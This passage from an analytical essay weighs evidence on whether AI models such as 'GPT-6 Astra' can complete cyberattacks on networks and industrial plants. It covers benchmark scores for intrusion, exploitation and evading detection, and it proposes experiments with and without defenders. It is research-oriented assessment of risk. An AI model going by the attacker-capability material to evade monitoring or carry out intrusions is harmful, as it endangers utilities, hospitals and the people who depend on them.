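Staff can remove intruders they notice, but people who still expect AI attacks to succeed can argue that staff have little time to do so. The security company CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to other systems, according to Axios. A faster attacker might finish before anyone responds. Irregular also found that Astra succeeded in 59 percent of its runs on CyScenarioBench, which includes monitoring that reacts to the attacker, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

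Irregular's shorter tests support the opposite view:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94 percent | 100 percent |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85 percent | 100 percent |
| Evading detection | 51 percent | 52 percent |

Astra was better at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection. If this also holds for later models, scores on undefended ranges will rise faster than success against networks with good monitoring. But the tests are short, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

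An experiment could settle much of this. Testers would run the same model on the same range with and without a professional defence team, and penalise the model when defenders remove it. The earlier estimate was that a 5 percent chance of detection at each step would cut the completion rate from 60 to 12 percent, and about 20 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a fall that large. Similar completion rates with and without defenders would support the view that undefended tests are a good guide, at least for networks like the one tested.

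### Whether skill or organisation limits attackers

Michael Sulmeyer, a former US defence official, argues in a paper for RAND that attackers mainly lack skill, because there have never been enough experts, and that AI can now do much of the experts' work. In February, he told Axios that he was worried about hospitals, because it would be "a very small step" for someone to ask a model to find vulnerable hospitals and take them offline. The same newsletter mentions a Russian-speaking group that used AI to plan and carry out attacks on more than 600 firewalls.

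GovAI instead argues that the hard part of a regional attack is coordinating many skills across many targets. The 600 firewalls don't refute this, because they were all the same brand, so attackers could reuse what they learned. Existing attackers also divide the work. Lee told CIO Influence that specialised groups were building access to industrial systems for "more capable adversaries" to use. If even well-resourced attackers need this arrangement, a few people with a model may struggle to do all the work themselves, though they might buy the access from someone else.

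Researchers could test whether coordinating several attacks is an obstacle in its own right by giving three people and a frontier model five replica plants with different equipment, and asking them to disrupt at least three within the same hour. They would first measure how often the team succeeds at a single plant. If that rate were 60 percent and the attacks didn't affect each other, the team should disrupt three or more plants about 68 percent of the time. A much lower rate would mean that coordination adds difficulty.

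### Whether defenders will adapt in time

AI also helps defenders, and most of the protection they need is already well known. In DARPA's 2025 competition, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and fixed 43, according to TechInformed. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that their advice is not new, which supports Lee's view that operators don't have to invent a defence against AI.

CyberScoop notes that governments have given much the same guidance for decades and many organisations still haven't followed it, which also counts against the optimists. It is unclear why these organisations would follow it within months. Government help may also be limited. Crellin reports that the Trump administration cut CISA's staff by around a third in 2025.

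The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* explains that industrial owners are slow to install fixes because they depend on the manufacturer's built-in software for 15 to 30 years and cannot change it themselves. It argues that most of their equipment needs better protection around it instead of a patch. Owners can sometimes add this protection quickly, for example by controlling remote access.

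The dispute therefore depends more on how quickly operators act than on how many flaws AI can fix. Researchers could survey the same few hundred small utilities every three months and count those with controllers exposed to the internet or default passwords still in use. The optimists would have a strong case if most of those utilities fixed these problems within four to seven months, the usual lag before open-weight models catch up. Arguments about the long run would offer little reassurance if the numbers hardly changed.

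### How far to trust secret or interested evidence

Some secrecy is unavoidable. OpenAI can't name a product with an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, and intelligence agencies can't always reveal how they know what hackers are doing. The best reason to believe OpenAI's verdict is that it led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release, which OpenAI would be unlikely to do for publicity alone.

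The strongest reason for doubt is that an alarming assessment can help sell a product. OpenAI offers Astra's advanced cyber abilities to vetted defenders, and the companies that warn about attacks often sell protection against them. Government warnings only partly resolve this doubt. According to CyberScoop, the Five Eyes agencies cited no secret evidence in their statement, and much of their reasoning matches what outside experts had already been saying, so the statement gives no reason to assume that the agencies know something the public doesn't.

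A dispute in June shows how a decision based on private evidence can go wrong. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after seeing a threat report from Amazon. Anthropic shut down access to the model and called the government's decision a misunderstanding. CyberScoop reported that older Claude models and open-source Chinese models could already do what the report described. If so, the report was a poor reason to restrict this model in particular, though it might still have described a real danger.

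Findings that go against their authors' interests deserve more trust. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its perfect ExploitBench score may be inflated, and Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reported that Astra had not beaten any fully hardened target.

Outsiders will be able to check some of the other evidence later. Once the makers of the browser and operating system have issued fixes, OpenAI can name both products and publish the exploits, and independent researchers can test whether the usual protections were on. The Five Eyes forecast will be harder to check unless the agencies state which ability they expect, who will have it and by what date.

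### The verdicts against the seven links

In the table, "affirmed" means the body or person said AI can do this, and "denied" means they said it can't or reported that it failed. A dash means the verdict doesn't address the link. Brackets show the limits of each mark.

Nobody in the table affirms that one operation could disrupt many separately run sites. The two bodies that affirm the last link say that AI lowers barriers or saves time and expertise, but neither published a comparison.

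| Verdict | Finding a flaw | Exploiting it | Completing an intrusion | Physical effect | Many sites | Few people | Not without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier, 2025 | Affirmed | – | Denied (2025 models) | – | – | – | – |
| Halstead, 2025 | – | – | Denied (most secure systems, 2025 models) | – | – | – | – |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Affirmed (as help to people) | – | Denied (without people) | – | – | – | – |
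| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Affirmed | Affirmed | – | – | – | – | – |
| AISI on Mythos Preview, April and May 2026 | Affirmed | Affirmed | Affirmed (no defenders) | Affirmed (simulation) | – | – | – |
| Dragos on Monterrey, 2026 | – | – | Affirmed (office network) | Denied (no new OT abilities) | – | – | – |
| Meserole, June 2026 | Affirmed | Affirmed | Affirmed (no defenders) | – | – | Affirmed (ordinary crime) | – |
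| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | – | Affirmed | – | – | – | – | Affirmed (in general terms) |
| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | – | Denied (top rung of ExploitBench) | Affirmed (no defenders) | – | – | – | – |
| US agencies on Siemens controllers, August 2026 | – | Affirmed (known flaws) | – | – | – | – | Affirmed (writing scripts) |
| Open letter, August 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
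| OpenAI on Astra, September 2026 | Affirmed | Affirmed | – | – | – | – | – |
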